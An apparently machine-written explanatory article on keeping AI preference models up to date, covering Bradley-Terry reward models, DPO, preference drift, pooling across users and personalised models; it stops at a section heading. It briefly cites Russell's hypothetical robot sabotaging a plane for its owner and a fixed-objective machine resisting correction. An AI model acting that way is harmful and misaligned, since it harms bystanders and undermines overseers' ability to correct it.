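# Keeping AI models of human preferences up to date

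## What a preference model is and how it goes out of date

A preference model is a program that learns to predict which of several outcomes a person or group would choose. Companies train AI assistants partly on people's choices between answers. A paid rater or an ordinary user sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. After training on many thousands of these picks, a preference model can predict which of two new answers people would pick, and the company uses those predictions to train the assistant. Recommender systems, which select the videos or products a website shows, rely on similar predictions.

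A preference model learns from choices that people made at a particular time. People later change their minds, and as they die, younger people with other views take their place. A model fitted to choices from 2023 will keep predicting what people wanted in 2023 until someone gives it newer evidence. Keeping such models current is a problem within AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act according to what people want or value. Most of the field's standard methods don't account for the need to update these models.

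### Preferences in the technical sense

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to somebody, and comparative because it ranks one thing against another, which calling something good does not do. The things compared can be trivial or important. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who uses "value" in the economist's sense, for how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell would rather say "preferences" than "values", because "values" suggests moral principles, which have little to do with most of what people want.

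*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery here is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and a complete future is everything that happens from now on. On this view, someone who takes a job in another city is choosing one such lottery over another. Nobody can be shown two complete futures to compare, so working preference models compare much smaller things, such as two paragraphs of text or two films. One source of error in these models is the gap between the small things they score and the futures people care about.

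Theorists usually add two conditions. Completeness means that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity means that someone who ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, also ranks X at least as high as Z. A model that gives every option a number assumes both conditions, because any two numbers can be compared and numerical order is transitive. Real people don't always have complete preferences. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts single scores for narrow matters such as groceries or travel plans, where people readily trade cost against quality, but rejects them for an assistant meant to help with a person's whole life.

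### Learning scores from choices

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a chosen over b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the score of option a, and the sigmoid turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a mushroom pizza has a score of 2 for one customer and an olive pizza has a score of 1. The difference is 1, and the sigmoid of 1 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that the customer will order mushroom about 73 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 times in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

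In practice, only the choices are known, so training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the sum of −log P over all the choices in the data. In the pizza example, an order of mushroom adds 0.31 to this sum and an order of olive adds 1.31, so a surprising choice moves the scores more than an expected one.

A score can also depend on the features of an option, which lets the model judge options that nobody has yet compared. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. In the Bradley-Terry version of their model, each participant has one weight per feature, and a patient's score is the weighted sum of that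 patient's features. The model is small enough that a person can interpret it by reading the weights. For example, a large weight on waiting time means the participant mostly favours whoever has waited longer.

A reward model does the same job for text, with a neural network in place of the eight weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual way to build one. Engineers take a language model, add a small output layer that produces a single score for a prompt and an answer together, and train it on pairs of chosen and rejected answers with the loss just given. They then train the assistant by reinforcement learning, in which the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from moving too far from its version before this stage. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an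 early and much-copied example, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Once the reward model is trained, it can score every new answer without human review, which makes the method cheap but also means that nobody is there to notice when the scores go out of date.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its inventors showed that the scores can be calculated from an assistant trained to the optimum under the objective above. The score of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of how much more probable the answer has become compared with the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is hard to compute, but it cancels because it is the same for both answers and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their scores. Engineers can therefore put the assistant's probabilities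 straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the assistant on the recorded choices. If training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, and the constant is 1, the implied probability of the human choice is 0.8. According to the textbook, DPO gives slightly worse results than reinforcement learning but is still widely used because it is simple, and the choice among methods of this family matters far less than the starting model and the data. Both DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model rely on the same recorded choices, so anything out of date in those choices affects both.

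### Where the assumption of fixed preferences enters

The Bradley-Terry formula has no variable for time, so option a has the same score, r(a), no matter when a choice was made. When engineers fit the formula to choices from several years, old choices therefore count as much as recent ones.

Suppose a preference model is fitted to 1,000 comparisons between an answer that opens with a long disclaimer and one that does not. In the 600 old comparisons, 90 percent of people chose the answer with the disclaimer. In the 400 recent ones, only 10 percent did. The model fitted to the pooled data predicts that 58 percent of people will choose the disclaimer, so it ranks that answer higher. That figure matches neither period, and the ranking is the opposite of what people now prefer. Adding more data with the same mix of old and recent comparisons would make the estimate more precise but leave the ranking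 wrong.

Without dates, a preference model cannot distinguish a change of mind from a mild preference that everyone shares, two camps that never agreed, or careless clicking, because any of these could produce a 58–42 split. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) says that for both reward models and DPO, changes of preference in the data "appear as label noise". *Controllable AI* (2026) lists two ways a learned reward fails: it goes out of date, or the AI system exploits its flaws. The paper adds that the penalty tying the assistant to its starting version limits how far the assistant moves but does not correct the reward.

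The assumption is common. According to *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), most existing pipelines train a single reward model on everyone's choices together. Keswani and colleagues describe collecting answers once as the standard approach for AI systems meant to follow people's moral views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption reasonable for systems that deal with people over short periods. It will probably do little harm in a model that ranks summaries of news articles for six months. It causes more trouble the longer a system is in use and the older its data gets.

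### Four ways to go stale

In the simplest case, a preference model goes out of date because a person changes their mind. A new parent who wanted short answers about a baby's fever may, after one bad night, want every caveat the assistant can supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways preferences change: people adapt to what is available, find out what they enjoy, reconsider what matters, and sometimes try to change their own tastes, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. Preferences can also change within days. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that the usual training data record what people think of an answer when they read it, before anyone has acted on it. A traveller may give an itinerary top marks on reading it and think much less of it after arriving at a closed museum, but the data will include only the first judgment.

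A population's average preference can also shift without anyone changing their mind, because the people in it change. Suppose a town's older residents want a quiet high street and the younger ones want bars open late. Thirty years later, the average resident favours the bars, though perhaps nobody has been persuaded. Demographers call this cohort replacement, and they can work out its size separately from the effect of people changing their minds. Surveying the same people again would miss it, since the survivors would give the same answers as before.

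A preference model can go out of date when the people it serves no longer resemble the people who supplied its data. A café that planned its menu by asking morning commuters will misjudge its customers once a college opens next door, even if the commuters' tastes haven't changed. Language models have the same weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that InstructGPT's developers described their method as fitting the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", namely the labellers and the people who wrote their instructions.

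Much recent training data involves no human raters. The textbook reports that most popular datasets for DPO and similar methods now use a leading AI model as the judge. For two open models of 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family. A new dataset made this way can still carry older preferences, because the judge learned about people from earlier data. It is unclear how outdated this makes the preferences in such a dataset, and the date it was created doesn't show this.

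Lastly, circumstances can change while underlying wants do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because they believe it prevents cavities. If the shopper stops believing this, the preference may disappear, even though the wish for healthy teeth is just as strong. Similarly, someone may stop preferring a holiday in Florida after seeing a forecast of hurricanes. If preferences are defined over complete futures, as Russell defines them, the shopper's preferences have not changed. The shopper ranks the futures as before and has only revised the odds of reaching them, but a model that scores tubes of toothpaste is now wrong.

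The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that much apparent preference change is of this last sort. They held that stable tastes, together with changes in information, prices and income, are enough to explain addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. The encyclopedia replies that people plainly experience their own tastes changing from childhood on, that behaviour shifts with age and hormones, and that self-restraint is hard to make sense of if there are no future appetites to curb. The reply seems right, though a record of purchases will often fit either explanation. The difference matters when repairing a model, because news about fluoride can correct a model of a shopper whose beliefs have changed, but a new taste can only be learned from the shopper.

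### Static and dynamic alignment

Static alignment aims an AI system at what people wanted when it was trained, while dynamic alignment aims it at what they want now. The two aims are the same when training ends, so no test of behaviour at that point could distinguish them, but they diverge when people's preferences change. For example, if a society comes to count the suffering of farm animals as a harm, a static system instructed to avoid harm will keep using its original, narrower idea of harm, while a dynamic one will adopt the broader idea.

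Static alignment is predictable, doesn't require monitoring users, and can't be redirected by false signals about what people want. It may be enough for a narrow job with a lasting purpose. But later people have to live with the wishes of earlier ones, and this problem grows the more the system decides.

Dynamic alignment needs a continuing supply of evidence. Russell argues that human preferences are in people, so a machine has to infer them from what people do, including their choices, requests, commands and failures to act. If no further evidence could ever arrive, the machine might as well average over its uncertainty and pursue the result as a fixed objective. For example, an assistant that cannot ask whether a passenger likes the window or the aisle should book whichever is more likely. If it can ask, it should do so before booking, because that works better than averaging. The assistant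 could eventually stop asking if preferences were fixed, since each answer would stay true. But when preferences change, old answers become less reliable and the assistant's uncertainty grows again. A system that stops receiving new evidence therefore becomes static, even if its designers intended it to be dynamic.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proposes a model that infers a person's scores without retraining, from a few example choices placed in its input. Periodic retraining, the more familiar remedy, produces a series of static systems, each current as of the day its data collection ended. Both approaches require someone to keep observing what people choose, which raises privacy questions that a static system mostly avoids after training.

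The work follows a rough order. Developers first decide whether to fit one model to everyone or, as Russell proposes, one to each person. As new answers come in, they separate real changes in preferences from noise and update the model, perhaps by giving older answers less weight. They then test it against what people now choose. For decisions with long-term effects, they may also try to forecast what people will want. Since an AI system can itself change the preferences it is meant to follow, someone also has to decide which preferences count.

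## One model for everyone or one for each person

People want different things, so it is hard to say what a single preference model should predict. In an April 2024 magazine essay, *The Babelian Tower Of AI Alignment*, Gardels treated this as a difficulty for the whole project of aligning AI with human values. He argued that no one conception of the good life suits every time and place, and asked whose values the machine would get. Russell replied that nobody he knew in the field planned to give a machine one universal set of values. He proposed that machines learn a separate model of each person.

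### Russell's proposal

Russell set out the idea in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) and restates its core as three principles in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. Its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behaviour. In practice, the machine would learn to predict, for each person, "which life that person would prefer", while treating its predictions as uncertain and incomplete.

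He calls "putting in values" a mistake because people can't write down what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a fixed objective will pursue whatever they did write, including the errors. The machine also has a reason to resist correction, since it would no longer achieve its original objective if corrected. In one of the book's examples, Harriet stops at a petrol station in the desert and sends her robot for coffee, but the station has none. If the robot takes the order as its goal, it travels two hundred miles to the nearest town and returns ten days later. A better robot treats the order as evidence that Harriet would like coffee and expected to find it nearby at a normal price, so it goes back and tells her there isn't any.

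On this view, a machine can serve people who disagree because it predicts their preferences without adopting them. A domestic robot in a vegetarian household learns not to cook meat, but if the neighbours borrow it for a dinner party, it can cook them steak. Russell compares the robot to a chef who learns dishes for customers with different tastes.

In principle, a machine could keep billions of models, one per person. Gardels reports that Russell thinks this is not much to ask of future systems, since Facebook already kept more than two billion individual profiles in 2019. Facebook's example shows that storage is feasible, but it is weaker evidence that a machine could predict each person's preferences, because a profile good enough for choosing someone's advertisements may reveal little about which life they would prefer.

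### What a pooled model learns

A small example shows the advantage of separate models. Suppose an office kitchen feeds 100 people. Sixty of them get 1 more unit of benefit from pasta than from rice. The other forty have trouble digesting wheat and get 3 more units from rice than from pasta. If the kitchen cooks both, everyone gets the dish they prefer and the total gain is 180 units. If it ranks the dishes once and serves the top one to everyone, it loses at least 60 of those units.

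Now suppose the kitchen can cook only one dish. A majority vote picks pasta, for a total gain of 60. Adding up the gains picks rice, for a total of 120. Choices alone don't show how much each person gains. If everyone picks the dish they prefer, the record shows 60 choices for pasta and 40 for rice. It would look the same if the sixty gained 3 each and the forty gained 1 each, but then pasta would have the larger total too.

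Standard training uses this sort of record. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what a model learns from such records when they leave out something that affected people's choices. They call the missing information "hidden context". The chooser's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's answers anonymously. The date of a choice can be too.

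Their main theorem concerns the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they win:

BC(a) = the average, over all options b, of P(a chosen over b)

Suppose the data are unlimited, every pair of options comes up equally often, and the model can give each option any score. Then the fitted Bradley-Terry score of a is higher than that of b exactly when BC(a) is higher than BC(b). This is because, leaving aside a small penalty on large scores, training stops when each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option's predicted wins rise with its score, so options with more wins get higher scores, regardless of how much anyone gained from them.

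With two dishes, the Borda count is just the majority vote, and pasta wins. Suppose salad is added to the menu, and the sixty rank the dishes pasta, rice, salad, while the forty rank them rice, salad, pasta. Pasta beats each of the others 60 percent of the time, so its average is 0.6. Rice beats pasta 40 percent of the time and salad every time, so its average is 0.7. Salad averages 0.2. Rice now wins, though nobody has changed their mind about pasta and rice and nobody ranks salad first. Here the rule happens to pick the dish with the larger total gain, but it would still pick rice if the sixty had been the ones with strong feelings.

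When a company adds new kinds of answers to the pool that raters compare, the ranking of the old answers can flip. Anyone updating the model who looks only at the scores could mistake this for a change in what people want.

Voters can also gain by lying under the Borda count, as voting theorists have long known. If the sixty pasta eaters pretend to rank rice last, the average for rice falls to 0.4 and pasta wins again with 0.6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence an AI system have the same incentive.

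Their example of the harm is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's choices teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

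Pooling is sometimes harmless. The same paper proves that, except for some unusual distributions, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option. These conditions roughly hold when people differ only by random noise, but not in the Pell Grant case, where the disagreement is concentrated on one option and the minority feel far more strongly than the majority. No method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always recover the ranking by average utility, even with unlimited data.

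### How much welfare pooling can cost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how bad the result can get. They divide the highest average utility that any permitted assistant could achieve by the average utility that the trained assistant does achieve. In the one-dish kitchen, serving pasta gives a ratio of 120/60, or 2. A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, and a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

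Their setting gives each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every option. Each person then chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by a number β that measures how reliably people choose what they value more. If each person supplies a single comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(β) = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

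D is about 1.1 when β is 1, about 1.7 when β is 3 and about 4.5 when β is 9. So the guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, which seems counterintuitive.

Rescaling the gains in the kitchen example so that the largest is 1 gives the pasta eaters a gain of 1/3. With β at 3, a pasta eater picks pasta 73 percent of the time and a rice eater picks rice 95 percent of the time. Rice wins 54 to 46 in the pooled record, because the people who care less make more mistakes. With β at 9, the pasta eaters pick pasta 95 percent of the time and the rice eaters almost always pick rice, so pasta wins 57 to 43. People's mistakes carried some information about how strongly they felt, and raising β removed most of it.

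The proof of the lower bound uses a population that makes this loss as large as possible. Suppose β is 9, and 18 percent of people value one dish at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 82 percent value that dish at 0 and every other dish at 0.05. Comparisons between any two dishes come out close to 50–50, so the data don't show which dish is special. Yet the special dish has an average utility of 0.18, and each of the others only 0.04.

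Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that people would choose, on average, at least half the time over any other permitted mix. Its distortion is exactly D(β), the lowest possible. Training with a reward model and training with DPO are equivalent in this setting, and both do worse because one set of scores can't reproduce all the win rates of a mixed population. If the assistant may move as far as it likes from its starting version, their distortion is at most D(β) squared but grows at least as fast as β. With the usual limit on movement, their distortion can grow exponentially in β, and it has no upper bound if the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently. The scores fit worst for pairs that people seldom compared, and the limit on movement can leave the assistant choosing between exactly those answers.

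These are worst cases for assistants that treat everybody alike, and results for real populations may be much better. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) studied assistants that can tell users apart by their settings, instructions or stored memory. If half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second, any policy that ignores who is asking has an average utility of 1/2, while a policy that gives each half its preferred answer has an average utility of 1.

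Their algorithm learns one policy for many groups at once, and a person may belong to several of them. Given enough data, the policy's distortion for each group is at most D(β), relative to the best single policy for that group. This bound approaches 1 for a group whose members nearly all share a favourite. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled data. So pooling left that group worse off, though by far less than the theory allows.

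Grouping users helps only if membership predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when it doesn't, the earlier lower bound applies again. Smaller groups also have less data. The error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the sample, so a group containing 1 percent of users needs a total sample about 100 times as large to match the accuracy for the whole population. A separate model for each person is the extreme case, where every group has one member.

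A separate model for each person can use how often that person picks one option over another, which anonymous pooling loses. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person made each comparison many times, a Bradley-Terry fit would recover that person's utilities, apart from an arbitrary constant. Someone who picks rice 95 times in 100 has a larger utility gap between the dishes than someone who picks pasta 73 times in 100. This assumes that everybody has the same β, because a careless eater with strong preferences and a careful eater with mild ones could have identical records.

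### When one decision affects everyone

Modelling each person separately postpones the problem of combining preferences, sometimes permanently. A kitchen that cooks both pasta and rice never has to weigh the pasta eaters against the rice eaters. If it cooks only one dish, it still needs a way to weigh them, even with perfect models of all 100 people. Russell gives the example of a robot in charge of the atmosphere. Its job is easy while everyone likes a blue sky, but once many people want a change, it has to look for a compromise, such as an orange sky on the third Friday of each month.

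Even a personal assistant needs some way to take other people's interests into account, because serving its owner well usually affects them. *Human Compatible* describes a "loyal" robot that attends only to its owner, Harriet. She has double-booked her wedding anniversary with a meeting with the secretary-general, so the robot arranges a computer malfunction that delays the secretary-general's plane. The robot's model of Harriet will rule this out if she cares about other people, but otherwise nothing in the model prevents it.

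Russell suggests adding up everybody's utilities and choosing the action with the highest total. In his reply to Gardels, he argues that a machine following this rule would automatically respect plural values. An action that affects only Chinese people would reflect their preferences, and one that affects only Americans would reflect theirs. When an action affects both and they disagree, somebody has to make a trade-off, whether that is an AI system, the United Nations or a company. He is right, but he concedes here that individual models don't settle the hardest cases. He also lists decisions that affect several people among the open research problems.

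The main theoretical support for adding up comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose each person's preferences among lotteries obey the usual axioms of expected utility, so that a utility function U_i represents them. Suppose the machine's preferences obey the same axioms. And suppose that whenever everybody prefers x to y, the machine prefers x too. Then, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out the result, the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum:

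U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

The version in *Human Compatible* uses a slightly different condition, which is that the machine must be indifferent between two outcomes whenever everyone is. The machine's utility can then depend only on the individual utilities. The expected utility of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of their utilities, and a function of the individual utilities that always preserves such averages has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

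The theorem doesn't specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal, because an impartial judge would imagine having the same chance of turning out to be any of the people affected. Someone who accepts the theorem but rejects that argument would need another way to choose the weights.

The theorem also tacitly assumes that everyone has the same factual beliefs. *Human Compatible* gives an example of two children whose beliefs differ. Alice wants to go to the cinema and is sure it will rain, while Bob wants to go to the beach and is sure it will be sunny. Both are happy with the plan "cinema if it rains, beach if it's sunny", since each expects to get the outing they want. In effect, the plan gives more weight to whoever turns out to be right. More generally, each person's weight has to change over time in proportion to the probability they gave to what then happened.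 If Alice had put the chance of rain at 80 percent and Bob at 20 percent, and they began with equal weights, rain would leave Alice with four times Bob's weight. CHAI (2020), Russell's research centre at Berkeley, counts this generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem among its first results on decisions for many people. Because the weights change, the combined objective can go out of date even while every individual model remains correct.

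### Arrow's theorem and the missing common scale

Harsanyi's machine has access to utilities. If it has only rankings, it runs into a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Take at least three options, at least two people, and a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one complete and transitive group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet all of these conditions:

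- If everyone ranks x above y, the group ranking does too.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x against y.
- No single person's strict preferences always decide the outcome.

The Borda count fails the second condition because salad changed the order of pasta and rice in the kitchen example. Majority voting on each pair meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a transitive ranking. If one person ranks the dishes pasta, rice, salad, another ranks them rice, salad, pasta, and a third ranks them salad, pasta, rice, then majorities prefer pasta to rice, rice to salad, and salad to pasta.

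Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, and adding strengths of preference to each person's model would not by itself solve the problem. The economist Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains even with utilities, if one person's cannot be compared with another's. Harsanyi and Russell's solution needs a common scale for different people's utilities.

A person's choices don't supply a common scale. If all of someone's utilities are multiplied by ten, the new numbers represent the same preferences. In the kitchen example, if the sixty really gained 3 units each instead of 1, pasta would beat rice by 180 to 120. *Human Compatible* quotes the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1871 that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another and we would never find out, so "no common denominator of feeling is possible". The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the opposite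 worry, that a "utility monster" might get so much out of everything that a machine maximising the total would give it the world's resources.

One convenient fix is to rescale everyone's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. This prevents a utility monster from dominating the result. But with only two dishes, a gain of 3 and a gain of 1 both become 1, so pasta wins by 60 to 40 and the rice eaters' digestion no longer affects the result. The result also depends on which options are on the list. Choosing this scale is an ethical decision about how much each person's feelings should count, and presenting it as measurement would be misleading.

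Jevons's doubt is probably too strong for everyday purposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who are sceptical of adding up utilities, still accept that one person's severe illness outweighs another's inconvenience from wearing a mask. They add that such comparisons need a moral justification, which utility theory can't provide. People make rough comparisons like this all the time, and a machine could learn to make them the way people do. That would be enough for cases like the mask, but it would help much less where people disagree about the comparison itself.

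### Cruelty, envy and people not yet born

Some people want others to suffer. A machine that gave every preference equal weight would help a sadist whenever the sadist's pleasure exceeded the victim's pain. Harsanyi proposed ignoring such preferences. Russell agrees, and in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) he suggests that machines "zero out" sadism, pride and envy. If Alice's utility rises when Bob's well-being falls, the machine would ignore that part of her utility and count the rest.

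Sadism is easier to deal with than envy, because envy is mixed up with ordinary wants. Part of the pleasure of a good job or a house with a view is that other people have worse ones. To remove that part, a machine would need to know how much of Alice's satisfaction comes from the view and how much from her neighbours' lack of one, which her choice of house doesn't show.

Deleting preferences also casts doubt on the claim that nobody is putting in values. Russell says in his reply to Gardels that your right to life outweighs another person's deeply held religious belief that requires killing you. Most people would agree, but designers still make that judgment and build it in, just as they do when they choose to add preferences together and weight them equally. Russell's proposal keeps designers from deciding what people should want, which is a real advantage over a list of values, but they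 still decide whose wants count and how much.

People not yet born have never chosen anything, so a machine has no behaviour of theirs to learn from. It can guess that they'll want clean water, and it can count what living people want for their descendants, but that doesn't count what the descendants themselves will want. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't help, because it assumes a fixed population. In that case, total and average utility always give the same ranking, so a designer can use either. But suppose a policy choice would lead either to 100 people with a utility of 10 each or to 300 people with a utility of 4 each. The second outcome has a higher total, 1,200 against 1,000, but a lower average. *Human Compatible* names how to compare populations of different sizes and how to compare utilities between people as the two most important debates for anyone designing machines to benefit many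 people. Both debates are more than a century old, and Russell doesn't expect a simple answer to either.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should follow the norms that the people affected would agree on for its role, rather than an aggregate of their preferences. On this view, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. Preferences still serve as evidence about people's values and reasons.

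Part of their case is that the data don't contain the preferences that Harsanyi's theorem is about. A rater who marks one answer as more helpful than another is judging how well it meets a standard, not reporting which answer would make the rater's life go better. Even sincere personal preferences can be the wrong ones to add up. Most users may say they'd enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories, but if asked whether such a model should exist, all things considered, they may want to give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of antisemitic trope, weighting all raters equally will train the system to miss it too. Giving more weight to the people it targets might be better.

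Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of hospitals, where nurses may learn to put holistic care and speaking up for the patient first, while doctors may concentrate on accurate diagnosis and treatment. A single model fitted to both groups' choices would blur this difference, which exists for good reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that anyone could or would build a machine that maximises the preferences of all humanity. The calculation is intractable, no company or government has an incentive to be that impartial, and a project on that scale would concentrate enormous power. A system that follows norms only has to learn a limited set of constraints, which people can debate in public. Where people can't agree on norms, designers could use the ones those people would probably agree to if they bargained. Or each group could run its own system, provided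 the systems do little harm to outsiders.

The best reply starts from the discussion of rules in *Human Compatible*. Russell expects a clever machine that works for a selfish owner to get around any list of prohibitions. It will cut in line at the supermarket, and walk past a stranger having a heart attack so that the ice cream doesn't melt. Legislators would have to pass hundreds of new laws a day to keep up. Humans don't exploit most loopholes, because they understand what the rules are for or aren't ingenious enough to find the gaps. To understand what the rules are for, a machine would need to know people's preferences.

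This argument works well against rules that constrain a machine pursuing some other goal. It works less well against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who want the system to aim at the norms themselves and to reason about how they apply in new situations. But an assistant can't follow a norm such as "respect the values of the person you are helping" without a model of that person. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this, and say that an assistant still has to learn what each user prefers. So the disagreement is smaller than it looks. An assistant could use agreed norms to settle what it may do to other people, and an individual model to settle what to do for its user within those limits. That seems better than using either one for everything.

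Norms also go out of date, so they still need updating. Anyone can read a written norm and see how old it is, but somebody has to organise the discussion that revises it. Li warns that this work falls on the communities concerned, so places with weak institutions may end up with worse-aligned systems.

### What a shared model does better

The strongest practical argument for a shared model is that it needs little data from each person. Suppose 10,000 users each make one comparison a month. A shared model gets 10,000 new comparisons a month, while each individual model gets one. If opinion shifts in March, the shared model can reflect the shift by April, while most individual models will still be based on older answers. Separate models therefore remove the errors that come from pooling people's answers, but they are slower to reflect a shift in opinion.

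A shared model also needs less surveillance, because developers can train it on people's choices without keeping their names. An individual model requires tracking the same person for years, and the more accurately it predicts which life that person would prefer, the more harm an employer, an insurer or a government could do with it. Russell's comparison with Facebook suggests that individual models are feasible, but it is less reassuring about privacy.

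Some decisions should come out the same whoever is asking. If a hospital used a preference model to allocate kidneys, like the one Keswani and colleagues studied, a patient's place in the queue should not depend on which doctor's model was used. The hospital would need one rule that patients can inspect and challenge.

A shared model can also give some warning of where it is likely to fail. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range means that something missing from the model's input is affecting people's choices in different ways. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the model's input didn't include which standard applied. In one version, the text the model was given could explain 89% of the variation in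 scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the two combined.

The ranges also helped reduce the preference for harmful answers. On prompts that people had written to trick chatbots into giving such answers, an ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. A model that judged each answer by the low end of its range did so 13 percent of the time, and its accuracy on harmless questions was only two percentage points lower. A developer could also use the ranges to decide when a shared score is good enough and when to ask the user.

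In *Human Compatible*, Russell expects a machine's model of each person to start from what machines have learned about other people, and then to be corrected by that person's own behaviour. People's preferences have a great deal in common, and machines can easily share what they learn. He imagines domestic robots arriving in Berkeley with broad expectations about American households. After some of them have met members of the local Green Party, a new robot in a Green household can assume that its owners are more likely than average to be vegetarian, to compost and to take the bus. It keeps those assumptions only until the household shows otherwise. How well this works depends on how much a machine can learn about one person from the evidence that person is willing to give.

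## Building a predictive model of each person

Researchers build models of individual people in two main ways. They can add a few numbers per user to a reward model to adjust its scores to that user's taste. Or they can give a language model a record of one person, such as an interview or a completed survey, and ask it to answer new questions as that person would. Researchers often call the result of this second method a digital twin.

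A personalised reward model learns from choices between answers, so it suits an assistant choosing what to say next. A digital twin can try to answer any question put into words, which brings it closer to Russell's idea of predicting which life a person would prefer.

### Shared features and personal weights

In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, the researchers chose the features that each participant's weights applied to. Nobody has a ready-made list of features for chatbot answers, so a personalised reward model learns them from everyone's choices together. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) writes a user's score for answer y to prompt x as

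r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_Jφ_J(x, y)

The feature functions φ are the same for all users, and only the weights w differ. For example, suppose the two features are brevity and warmth (learned features are rarely this easy to name). Answer A has 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and answer B has 1 for brevity and 3 for warmth. Ana's weights are 1 and 0.5, so A scores 3.5 for her and B scores 2.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, she will choose A about 73 times in 100. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.7, so A scores 1.3 for him and B scores 2.3, and he will choose A about 27 times in 100.

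*LoRe* (2025) starts with an existing reward model that turns each prompt and answer into a long list of numbers. From those numbers it learns a handful of features, along with weights for each user, that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new user, it keeps the features fixed and learns only that person's weights. With eight features, this means estimating eight numbers instead of retraining a network with billions of parameters.

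LoRe requires the weights to be positive and to add up to 1, which makes some disagreements hard to represent. If there is only one feature, no user can dislike what another likes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) allows negative weights. On artificial users with opposed tastes and a single feature, its method predicted 89 percent of choices correctly, while LoRe predicted 51 percent, which is close to guessing.

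*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* skips even this small fit, but proves that the one-layer transformer it studies will mispredict some new users no matter how many example choices it gets. The transformer condenses the examples into a kind of average, and a single fixed linear step can't recover the right weights for every user from that average. Adding response times solved the problem, since how fast someone decides carries information about how strongly they feel. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit can recover the weights from choices alone if there are enough of them, so the errors seem to come from skipping the fit rather than from missing information in the choices.

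### Starting a new user at the average

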